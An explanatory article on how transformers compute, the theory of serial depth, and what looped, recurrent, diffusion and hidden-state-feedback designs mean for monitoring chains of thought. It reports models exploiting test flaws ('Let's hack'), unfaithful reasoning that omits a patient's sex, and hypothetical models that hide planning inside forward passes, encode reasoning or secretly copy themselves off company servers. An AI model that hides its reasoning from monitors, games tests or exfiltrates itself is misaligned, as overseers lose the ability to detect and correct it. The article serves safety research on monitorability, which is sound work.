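# Techniques that extend serial computation in AI models, and what they mean for monitoring chains of thought

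## How a transformer computes, and why its reasoning can be read

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all the leading models use a design called the transformer, which runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and produces one new piece of text per run. Since about 2024, developers have also trained models to work through hard questions in writing before they answer. This written working, called the chain of thought, is mostly in ordinary language, so people and automated monitors can check it for signs that the model is about to cheat, deceive or sabotage.

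That kind of monitoring relies on a limit in the transformer's design. A transformer can take only so many computing steps in a row before it has to write something down. AI companies and academic groups are working on several ways to give models more steps, some of which require no writing. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) described the alarm among safety researchers when the press reported that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model with one of these.

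### One token's way through the layers

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of two models whose weights anyone can download. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, is the example here. Its vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, and for each one the model stores a list of 2,880 numbers called an embedding. The embeddings of the tokens in the text are the input to the bottom layer.

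The list then passes through 36 layers. Each layer adds information to it, so the same 2,880 slots hold more and more about the token and its context. In the early layers, the list holds little beyond the word *bank*, but some layers later it may also hold the fact that this bank belongs to a river. The list at each layer is called the hidden state, or the residual stream, because layers add to it instead of overwriting it. Nobody can read it directly, since the numbers have no labels.

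A layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only place where information moves between tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the standard arithmetic. For the token at position *i*, the model computes a list of numbers called a query. For every position *j* up to and including *i*, it computes a key and a value. The better the query matches a key, the more weight that position gets:

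weight(*i*, *j*) = softmax over *j* of (query*ᵢ* · key*ⱼ* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Attention then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another learned matrix and adds the result to the hidden state at position *i*. In "Anna lost her keys because she was tired", the query at "she" might match the key at "Anna", so that attention adds the information that Anna is the subject to the hidden state at "she". The layer computes all its keys and values from the hidden states produced by the layer below, and much of the later argument depends on this. The layer's other part, the feed-forward block, transforms each position's hidden state separately.

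At the top, the model turns the last hidden state into one score for each of the 201,088 tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Everything from the embedding to the probabilities is one forward pass. The software then adds the sampled token to the end of the text and starts the next pass by feeding that token's embedding in at the bottom.

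Each pass needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) divides the work into two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In the decode phase, it handles one new token at a time and appends that token's keys and values. In gpt-oss-120b, every layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each 64 numbers long. Each token therefore adds 1,024 numbers per layer and nearly 37,000 across all layers.

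### Why hidden work cannot go on for ever

A later token can therefore look up much of what the model computed at earlier ones, none of it readable. This doesn't allow hidden reasoning of any length, because results only move up through the layers. The output of layer 20 at one token feeds layer 21 at that token and at later ones, but never layer 20 or any lower layer. In a 36-layer model, a later token that picks up the result at layer 21 has sixteen layers left to work with, counting layer 21, however many tokens have passed.

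*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) draws a transformer's computation as a grid, with layers stacked upwards and tokens running to the right. Hidden information can move up or to the right. Only the sampled token gets back down to the bottom, and it carries very little information, less than 18 bits for a choice among 201,088 possibilities.

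So a forward pass is wide and shallow. Addition illustrates the difference between width and depth. Suppose a large group of people has to add 1,024 numbers. They add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and after ten rounds they have the total. Twice as many numbers would take one more round.

Whether a task is serial depends on whether a shortcut exists, not on how the obvious method looks. Suppose each row of a 1,024-row table holds the number of another row, and the task is to start at row 1 and follow these pointers for 1,000 steps. A helper who wants to begin at step 500 does not know which row that is. But with one helper per row, all the helpers can at the same time replace their row's pointer with the pointer in the row it leads to. Each row then points two steps ahead, and further rounds make this four, then eight, so that ten rounds cover 1,024 steps.

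For some tasks there is probably no such shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, which computes each row of black and white cells from the row above. Each cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. There are only eight rules, but finding the colour of a cell many rows down generally requires working through the rows in order, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The paper makes the same point with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the easy ones. The paper also notes that its results concern the worst case, so a parallel method may handle most instances that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough and need far fewer sequential steps.

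### Writing as a way back to the bottom

A model can get around this limit by writing a chain of thought. Once it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result at the bottom layer in the next pass and use all its layers again. The smaller of the two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b, has 24 layers and writes an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on AIME, a US high school mathematics contest. If every token built on the one before, the computation would run through about 480,000 layers in sequence, compared with 24 for a direct answer.

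The real chain is surely shorter, because much of the text restates or checks things, but the writing still helps a lot. Users can set the model's reasoning level to low, medium or high, and it writes more at higher levels. On the 2025 contest, without tools, OpenAI measured 37.1% correct answers at the low level, 72.1% at medium and 91.7% at high. These figures do not isolate the effect of serial steps, since a longer text also involves more total computation and gives the model more chances to catch a mistake.

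### Necessity and propensity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety argument on this architecture. The paper has 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. It gives two reasons why chains of thought may reveal misbehaviour.

One reason a model's reasoning can be read is that the model sometimes has to write it down. The worst things a model might do, such as secretly copying itself off the company's computers, take planning, and long planning takes more serial steps than one pass allows. A transformer can carry out a chain of that length only through its text. People can read that text because the model learned from human writing and by default uses words the way people do. If all of this holds, a model cannot work out such a plan without leaving readable traces of it.

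The third statement, which concerns the model's architecture, is the firmest. Korbak and colleagues treat the first as an open question, because some dangerous actions may need hardly any reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. They also acknowledge that a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings, or write down harmless parts of its reasoning while doing the incriminating part within its forward passes.

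The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write down what they are doing even when they don't need to. Researchers have found reasoning that contains phrases like "Let's hack" just before the model exploits a flaw in a test. Monitors can use this habit but can't rely on it, because a model might drop it if it realises someone is reading its reasoning, or if its developer penalises long chains of thought during training.

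Necessity depends on architecture, because the number of layers and the connections between them limit how long a hidden chain can get. Training can teach a model to use its 36 layers better, but it cannot add more. Propensity depends on training, and a developer could lose it without changing the architecture. The division is not perfectly clean, because architecture forces the model to pass something through the text, but training makes that text plain English. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the plain English to pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to imitate human text. Reinforcement learning on hard problems comes afterwards and rewards whatever text leads to the right answer, readable or not. They judge that pretraining still shapes the chain of thought more, but warn that this may change if developers scale up the reinforcement learning.

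Newer experiments have also exposed a gap in the necessity argument. A task may require a chain of thought that doesn't show what the monitor is looking for. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, diagnose thyroid patients from records with 22 attributes. They kept only the cases that the model diagnosed correctly less than 1% of the time when it had to answer directly, so it needed the written reasoning. Then they deleted the sentence with the patient's sex and compared the results.

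The comparison gives a minimum for how often the sentence mattered. If, for example, the diagnosis were right 80% of the time with the sentence and 60% without it, at least a quarter of the right answers would be due at least partly to the sentence. For patient sex, the actual figure was at least 19%, and the chains of thought almost never gave it as a factor. When the researchers inserted the sentence only after the model had settled on an answer, it had about 7% of its full effect. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written reasoning, possibly as many small effects that no reader would notice.

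This narrows the necessity argument but leaves its central claim intact. A bias can influence a long computation without the model ever reasoning about it, but a model planning to evade detection would presumably have to work on the plan over many passes. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work again when a model has to reason about such a plan, but they did not test this, and their experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters.

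### Five routes to more serial steps

Developers can lengthen a model's serial computation in several ways:

- A model can write more tokens, and each extra pass then leaves a readable trace.
- A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token; in a worked example on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a four-layer model that goes through its two middle layers three times takes eight steps where it used to take four.
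- A model can hand its final hidden state directly to the next pass as input, with no sampled token in between.
- A text diffusion model drafts a whole passage at once and then revises all of it over several rounds.
- Test-time training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that define its layers, while the model is in use, so that earlier text alters the computation that later text goes through.

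These routes affect monitoring by extending opaque serial depth, the longest run of serial steps with no human-readable result along the way, and they extend it by very different amounts. Looping through layers a small, fixed number of times is like making the stack of layers somewhat taller, which developers could always have done. Passing hidden states from one forward pass to the next gives the model a second way, besides the tokens it generates, to send results back to the first layer, so the hidden chain can grow with every pass.

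### Legible, faithful, monitorable

When people say that a technique makes a model's reasoning "less transparent", they may be referring to any of several properties, and the technique can weaken one without affecting another.

Legibility is whether a person or a monitoring model can understand the written reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade legibility from 0 to 4, along with coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. Five reasoning models from 2025 scored between 97% and almost 100% of the maximum for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage, on hard problems they had solved. Reasoning can be complete but illegible, for example if it is written in an encoded alphabet. For techniques that add hidden steps, the opposite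 is more worrying, because a model could keep writing perfect English while leaving out more of the steps.

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. The thyroid diagnoses were legible but unfaithful because of what they left out about the patient's sex. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, since that would require fully reading the hidden states. Researchers instead test it one piece at a time, by changing something in the prompt or inside the model and checking whether the text accounts for the effect.

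Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Safety work ultimately needs this property, which depends on who the overseer is and what behaviour they are looking for. A chain of thought that leaves out most of the computation can still be monitorable for cheating if the model reliably mentions the cheating. A monitor can also fail when the chain of thought is faithful, if it lacks the skill to judge the reasoning.

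Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for cases where reasoning has one of these properties without the other. In one study, they had a 14-billion-parameter model search program code for security holes. They found a direction in its hidden states that correlated with having identified a hole. Suppressing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen directions. This is modest evidence, of borderline statistical significance, that the stated reasoning step had something to do with the answer. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models, which saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference solution, gave the same grade as the human experts on only 42% of the analyses. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched the experts on 53%. In one case the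 jury accepted an explanation of a memory error that was based on a clear misunderstanding of how the programming language marks the end of a string.

Their other study had the opposite result. The model answered factual questions, some with a hint attributed to an authority, and a monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed. But a rule based only on the final answers did equally well, and seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed. So although the monitor was right about the behaviour, it remained unknown whether the reasoning it had read was faithful.

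## What theorems say about fixed depth, written steps and loops

The necessity argument assumes that some computations don't fit into one forward pass. Theorists study this by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each take in some bits and output one. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which measures how many steps have to happen one after another.

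What matters in this theory is how size and depth grow as the input gets longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use these four classes of problems, among others:

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow polynomially (like *n*² or *n*³, but not like 2ⁿ), and an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs at once. Such circuits provably can't tell whether a long string of bits has an odd number of ones.
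- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. This makes counting possible, and even adding up a long list of numbers at a fixed depth.
- NC¹ allows only gates with one or two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs over ten rounds follows this pattern.
- P contains everything an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, all in sequence if need be.

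Each class contains the ones before it. AC⁰ is provably smaller than TC⁰, but nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, or even than P. Most of the limits below depend on the widely held conjecture that it is smaller.

### What written steps add

A forward pass can be described as a wide, shallow circuit in which attention works much like a gate with unlimited inputs. Li and colleagues proved that, without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in AC⁰ if it rounds every intermediate result to a fixed number of bits. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input length, the limit is TC⁰, though they proved this only for a simple number format without exponents.

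They also proved that a transformer that writes *T* intermediate tokens can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can. Their construction computes one gate per forward pass. The model's position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text, holds the type of the next gate and the location of its two inputs. Attention fetches those two values, the feed-forward block applies the gate, and the model writes the result as a token. That token enters at the bottom layer in the next pass, so the circuit can be arbitrarily deep. With polynomially many tokens, the transformer can solve every problem in P.

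The theorem allows different weights for each input length, which is more freedom than a real model has. It also doesn't show that people could read the text, because the chain of thought in the proof is a string of zeros and ones that means nothing without the circuit diagram. The theorem therefore supports only the architectural part of the necessity argument, not the claim that the text will be in plain English.

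A very short chain of thought adds nothing in this theory. Ten binary tokens allow only 1,024 different texts, so a wide circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. This works whenever the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal had likewise found that a logarithmic number of steps adds little power, while a number proportional to the input length adds much more on sequential problems.

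### Five balls and a long list of swaps

The standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is keeping track of five objects. Suppose balls A, B, C, D and E lie in slots 1 to 5, and the instructions are to swap slots 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. A model that can write would produce one row per instruction:

- CBADE
- CBEDA
- CDEBA

For each row it needs only the row before and one instruction, which is equally easy at the thousandth swap and at the first.

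Without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to use a shortcut. It can merge neighbouring instructions before working out where any ball is. Together, the first two swaps move the ball in slot 3 to slot 1, the ball in slot 5 to slot 3, and the ball in slot 1 to slot 5. Merging 1,024 instructions in pairs takes ten rounds, as adding 1,024 numbers does. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a fixed stack of layers can perform.

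Those extra rounds are probably unavoidable. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into a list of rearrangements of five objects. A fixed-depth method for such lists would therefore solve everything in NC¹ at fixed depth, which would make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. Adding a long list of numbers modulo 7 is much easier, because the order doesn't matter and the model only has to count.

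Li and colleagues trained small transformers on both tasks. On the five-object task, models without a chain of thought mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing among five numbers. Models trained to write out the intermediate arrangements solved it. Because written steps also give a model more to learn from, the researchers added a third condition in which models had to predict the same intermediate arrangements but could not read them back in. These models also failed, which suggests that the extra serial steps made the difference, not the extra training signal. On the addition task, shallow models in this third condition did well on lists of reasonable length.

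### How far a little more depth goes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied looped transformers that repeat their middle layers more often on longer inputs. The number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the input length, so each doubling adds one repeat. An input of 1,024 tokens gets ten, and an input of a million gets twenty. They proved that this is enough to solve the five-ball problem, using a construction that repeats a block of eight layers and ends with nine more.

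A version without shared weights needs four layers for each doubling of the list's length, plus five more. By that formula, a 36-layer transformer could handle a list of about 128 rearrangements in one forward pass, and an 80-layer one could handle about 260,000. The theorems about fixed depth therefore allow a good deal of hidden sequential work on inputs of ordinary length.

Trained models came fairly close to this. Merrill and Sabharwal trained unlooped transformers on 100 million lists of rearrangements and recorded the longest list on which each model still reached 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. On their fitted curves, going from 6 to 24 layers raised the length from about 23 to more than 300, while making a 6-layer model eight times as wide raised it only from about 9 to 30. They kept the best of several training runs for each size, so a typical run would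 do worse.

Looping also helps a transformer decide whether any route connects one town to another on a map of one-way roads. The looped transformer first records which towns are one road apart, then which are at most two apart, then four, doubling the distance with every loop. Many helpers can follow a table of pointers in the same way. For 1,000 towns the transformer needs only ten loops, but the proof also adds *n*³ blank tokens, one for each combination of a start, a stopover and a destination. That would be a billion tokens, so the proof shows what is possible but doesn't offer a practical design.

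A transformer that writes only a logarithmic number of tokens remains in TC⁰. One loop can therefore add more computational power than one written token, because a loop passes on the hidden states at every position and a written step passes on only one token.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) gives constructions in which the number of written steps matches a circuit's size, while the number of loops matches its depth. A circuit with 1,000 gates in ten rows of 100 would take about 1,000 written steps but only about ten loops. The number of steps also matches depth for Coconut, a method that feeds the final hidden state back in as the next input. The looped or Coconut model has to be wider, because it must hold the results of a whole row of gates at once.

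Xu and Sato also found an advantage for written steps. A model that samples its tokens at random can estimate the number of solutions to certain problems by trying many possibilities, while a deterministic looped model may fail. This advantage comes from randomness, so it gives no reason to expect that a looped model would need to write down a plan.

### Filler tokens and the number of loops

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, that give a model more positions to compute at. They add width but no depth, because they are all fixed in advance and the model can process them in parallel. The model's results don't get back to the bottom layer, because the next token is the same whatever the model computes.

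Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Each blank token provides workspace for checking a different combination of positions in the input. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, showed that the limit is AC⁰ when numerical precision is held to a fixed number of bits. Blank tokens can still be useful within these limits. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites tests in which recent frontier models gained from such filler tokens without special training, though earlier models had not.

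With blank tokens and loops together, the power depends on how fast the number of loops grows:

- If it stays fixed, the model remains in TC⁰. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that repeating a block *r* times corresponds to a circuit *r* times as deep, and a fixed multiple of a fixed depth is still fixed.
- If it grows like the logarithm or a power of it, the model can solve the problems that many processors could solve together in very little time. Theorists call this class NC. By the usual conjectures it is smaller than P, so a long chain of thought can still do more.
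- If it grows as fast as the chain of thought would have, the text is no longer necessary. Xu and Sato cite a proof that a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought with the same number of iterations.

We therefore can't conclude much about monitoring just from knowing that a model is looped. A small, fixed number of loops may matter a lot in practice, but only a model that keeps looping until it has finished could in principle do all its reasoning without writing any of it down.

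### Recurrent models that a parallel computer can shortcut

State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, are an alternative to transformers. They read a text token by token and update a memory as they go:

*hᵢ* = *Aᵢ* *hᵢ*₋₁ + *Bᵢ* *xᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the input at position *i*, *hᵢ* is the memory after reading it, and the matrices *Aᵢ* and *Bᵢ* control how much of the old memory to keep and how to add the new input. Each memory depends on the previous one, so after 1,000 tokens this looks like a hidden chain of 1,000 steps.

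Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba stay within TC⁰, like transformers, even though they update a state step by step. A savings account shows how this is possible. Each day's balance is the previous balance plus interest and any deposit, so one could calculate it day by day. But each deposit grows by a factor that depends only on later interest rates, so 1,000 clerks could each calculate the final value of one deposit, and the balance would be the sum of their results. This works because the update only multiplies and adds. If the bank reset every negative balance to zero, the clerks could no longer treat each deposit separately.

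Older recurrent neural networks have a nonlinear step of that sort in every update. In the experiments, a one-layer network of this type learned to track rearrangements of five objects at every sequence length tested, whereas transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences.

Newer designs fall in between. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses DeltaNet and RWKV-7, whose updates are still linear but mix the numbers in the memory with one another. These models can solve the five-ball problem and some harder ones, which puts them beyond TC⁰ if the usual conjectures hold. They are nearly as easy to run in parallel as transformers. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, the paper estimates that they need about three times the depth of a transformer. Nonlinear networks would probably need 16 to 20 times the depth, and more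 if their memory can hold very long numbers.

The number of updates in a recurrent model can greatly overstate how much serial work it does. Whether the same result can be computed in fewer serial steps depends on the form of the update, and a nonlinear update may well allow a long hidden chain of serial steps.

### From long lists to harmful plans

Like the result on Rule 110, all of these limits concern the worst case, so a model may still get most lists of swaps right, especially if few of the swaps involve the ball in question. The input format also matters. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that tracking a chess game is as hard as the five-ball problem if each move is written only as its starting and target squares. Standard chess notation also includes the piece, which may make the task easier.

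A proof that some setting of the weights would work doesn't mean that training will find it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also tested a kind of rearrangement that TC⁰ circuits can handle at fixed depth, and their transformers still needed more layers for longer lists. Either transformers can't do everything that TC⁰ allows, or the fixed-depth solution is hard to learn. A trained model may therefore be able to hide less work from monitors than the theorems permit.

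None of these papers analyses planning, and it is unclear whether a harmful plan would require written steps or loops. A model searching 500 servers for one that nobody watches could check them all in parallel. Predicting how a security team would respond to each of 30 successive moves looks more serial, because every response changes the next move. But the theorems are about inputs that keep getting longer, so they can't settle whether a particular model has enough layers for a fixed number of moves such as 30. The model might also have read a similar plan during training and only need to recall it.

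## Calculating how much a model can compute without writing

An overseer judging a particular model needs to know how long a chain of hidden steps it can run. Counting its layers gives a rough answer, but this is unreliable when designs differ because there is no agreed definition of a layer. For example, normalisation, which rescales a hidden state to a standard size, could count as a layer or as part of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid this problem by counting steps in a circuit, and they base their exact definition of opaque serial depth on this count.

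### Counting steps in a circuit

The wires in these circuits carry ordinary numbers instead of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gates. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two. The other applies a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. Each gate counts as one step.

The paper's worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two steps. In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). The output needs one step of multiplication and two of addition. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. In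 large models, most of the depth comes from long sums. Adding 4,096 products in pairs takes 12 steps.

A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, counting only circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, a huge lookup table covering every possible input would make deep computations look shallow. Nobody can realistically find the shallowest circuit for a large model, but any circuit within the limit that computes the function gives an upper bound. All the depths in this section are upper bounds, so the true depths may be lower.

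Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate opaque serial depth by marking some points in the circuit as readable, including the input and the output, and measuring the depth of the longest stretch between readable points. In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so the longest stretch is a single forward pass over the longest text the model can handle.

They calculated bounds for Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download:

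| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by automated tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The hand-calculated depth is between 173 and 188 steps per layer for every model, so within this family the measure adds little to a count of layers. Text length also has little effect on depth. Doubling it adds only 20 steps to the 27B model, because only ten of the model's layers attend to the whole text, and each of the two sums in such a layer gets one step longer.

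The automated tool analyzes the code of a network written in JAX, a Google programming framework, and adds up the depths of the basic operations along the longest path. It takes a few seconds, whereas a calculation by hand can take hours. Its results are 27% to 29% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses simplifications that a person would notice. A developer can run it on a design before training it.

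Comparisons between different designs need more care, because the models may also differ in size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried the tool on a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. The tool gave a figure of 4,096, far below the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones, which use all their weights for every token. But the model they tested was narrower than Gemma and had 28 layers to Gemma's 48.

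Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* when they applied the tool to newer Google models. Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, has a bound of 21,235, while the larger, dense Gemma 4 31B has a bound of 13,750. It is not clear how much of this gap is real, because the tool does not look for the shallowest circuit and part of the difference may come from how the code is written.

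### Which points count as readable

The calculated depth depends much more on what counts as readable than on errors of this size. Engels and colleagues also calculated the depth of DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that passes both draft tokens and lists of numbers from one round of revision to the next. Its depth is 608,016 if nobody can read what passes between rounds, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, but 23,571, or 1.1 times, if people can read it. The higher figure assumes the maximum of 48 rounds, though in practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

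Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether people can read the information at a given point in a model's computation. One is to test whether an overseer can use that information to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at what training rewarded at that point. If the model learned to imitate human text there, and little has pushed it in another direction since, people can probably read the result.

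Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second approach into fixed conditions. They did this work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published a first version in September 2026. They call their measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A point in the circuit counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

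- The model started out by learning to imitate human-understandable material at that point. Text, code, images and audio all qualify, and so does the output of other models that meet the conditions.
- The point can output only tokens that got their meaning from this training, apart from a few markers with a defined meaning, such as the end of a text. Hidden states and invented symbols don't qualify.
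- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data. Without this condition, a developer could train a model to encode its hidden states as English-looking text and decode them again in the next pass.

They add a fourth condition for clarity, although they think the others already imply it. A point doesn't count as readable if training backpropagates through it. Backpropagation works backwards from an error to calculate how each number along the way should have been slightly different. Sampling a token interrupts this calculation. If a developer found a way to carry it through the token into the previous pass, training could gradually turn the token into a code that helps the next pass but means nothing to a person.

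The two groups disagree about some designs, such as a method that feeds the model a weighted mixture of several candidate tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call this readable, since the mixture consists of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would reject that label because pretraining did not include such mixtures.

The table shows how depth grows under each approach. *L* is the number of layers, *D* the length of the hidden state, *T* the number of tokens in the text and *C* the number of hidden reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

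| Design | Bound from Brown-Cohen and colleagues | NLS depth according to Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) | One forward pass |
| Recurrent blocks | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* | Moderately more than a transformer for Mamba and DeltaNet |
| Hidden states fed back | *C* × *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) | One forward pass times the number of steps |
| Text diffusion | One forward pass, if the drafts are readable | The same if only tokens pass between rounds, otherwise one pass times the number of rounds |
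| Hidden memory kept between conversations | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | Set by the longest chain of stored memories |

The formula in the second row assumes that the memory is updated one token at a time. As far as anyone knows, this gives the right count for a nonlinear recurrent network. But Mamba and DeltaNet allow the parallel shortcuts described in the previous section, so a much shallower circuit can compute the same function.

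### Working the numbers

NLS depth also uses more powerful gates. Any function that takes two 32-bit numbers and returns another 32-bit number counts as a single step, and the circuit may contain up to 10²⁶ gates. Sheffield and colleagues prefer this fixed limit to a polynomial one because "polynomial" is defined only for a family of ever larger networks. Google's bounds remain valid under these rules for any model that calculates with at most 32 bits, but tighter bounds are often possible.

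Redwood Research works this out for Gemma 3 1B. In 22 of the model's 26 layers, attention looks back over at most 512 tokens. Such a layer takes 73 steps, 45 for attention and 28 for the feed-forward block. The attention part breaks down as follows:

- Computing queries, keys and values takes 10 steps. Each is a sum over the 1,152 numbers of the hidden state, which would normally take 11, but two 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit number and this saves a step.
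- Comparing a query with a key takes 9 steps, and scaling the result and applying the exponential function in softmax takes 2.
- Adding up the weighted values of 512 tokens takes 10 steps, and dividing by the total weight takes 1.
- The final matrix multiplication takes 10 steps, and normalising the result and adding it to the hidden state takes 3.

The other four layers look back over all 32,768 tokens, so the sum over tokens takes 16 steps instead of 10 and the layer takes 79. Scoring the vocabulary and finding the best of its 262,144 tokens takes 32 more. The total is

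22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

This is less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. Much of the difference comes from normalisation, which accounts for 82 of the 169 steps in their version of a 512-token layer. Redwood runs most of that work alongside the matrix multiplications, so it adds hardly any depth.

A depth figure means little on its own because it depends on which gates are permitted and how hard someone has tried to shorten the circuit. Redwood recommends that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculating both the same way.

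For an ordinary transformer, Redwood gives a rule of thumb:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

Width is the length of the hidden state, context is the maximum number of tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The rule assumes that every layer attends to all the preceding text and that the feed-forward block is four times as wide as the hidden state. Gemma 3 1B doesn't fit these assumptions exactly, but the rule gives 26 × 76 = 1,976, close to the detailed result.

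An invented model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of about a million tokens (2²⁰) takes 4 × 13 + 20 + 17 = 89 steps per layer. The table applies the rule to this model and some variants. The figures come from arithmetic and do not describe any real system.

| Version of the invented model | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 × 89 | 5,340 |
| Twice the context | 60 × 90 | 5,400 |
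| Twice the width | 60 × 93 | 5,580 |
| Twice the layers | 120 × 89 | 10,680 |
| Original layers run twice in a loop | 2 × 5,340 | 10,680 |
| 1,000 steps of hidden-state feedback | 1,000 × 5,340 | 5,340,000 |

Making the model wider or giving it more text to read barely changes the calculated depth. Running the 60 layers twice has the same effect as stacking 120, and OpenAI's chief scientist used this kind of comparison when he said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Feeding hidden states back increases depth far more. If the original model wrote 1,000 readable tokens instead, its depth would stay at 5,340.

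The figure for the looped model assumes that the first loop at a new token can't read results from the second loop at earlier tokens. But some looped designs save memory by letting later loops overwrite the keys and values that earlier loops stored in the KV cache. An early loop at one token can then use a result from a late loop at the previous token, and so on through the text. The hidden chain in such a model grows with the number of tokens, even though each token goes through only a few loops.

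### How fast depth has grown

According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in a written chain of thought has an NLS depth above 17,000. The depths of closed models are unknown, but Redwood would be surprised if any had more than twice that.

Developers have mostly made models larger without making them much deeper. Across open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token), so a model with 16 times as many active parameters is about twice as deep.

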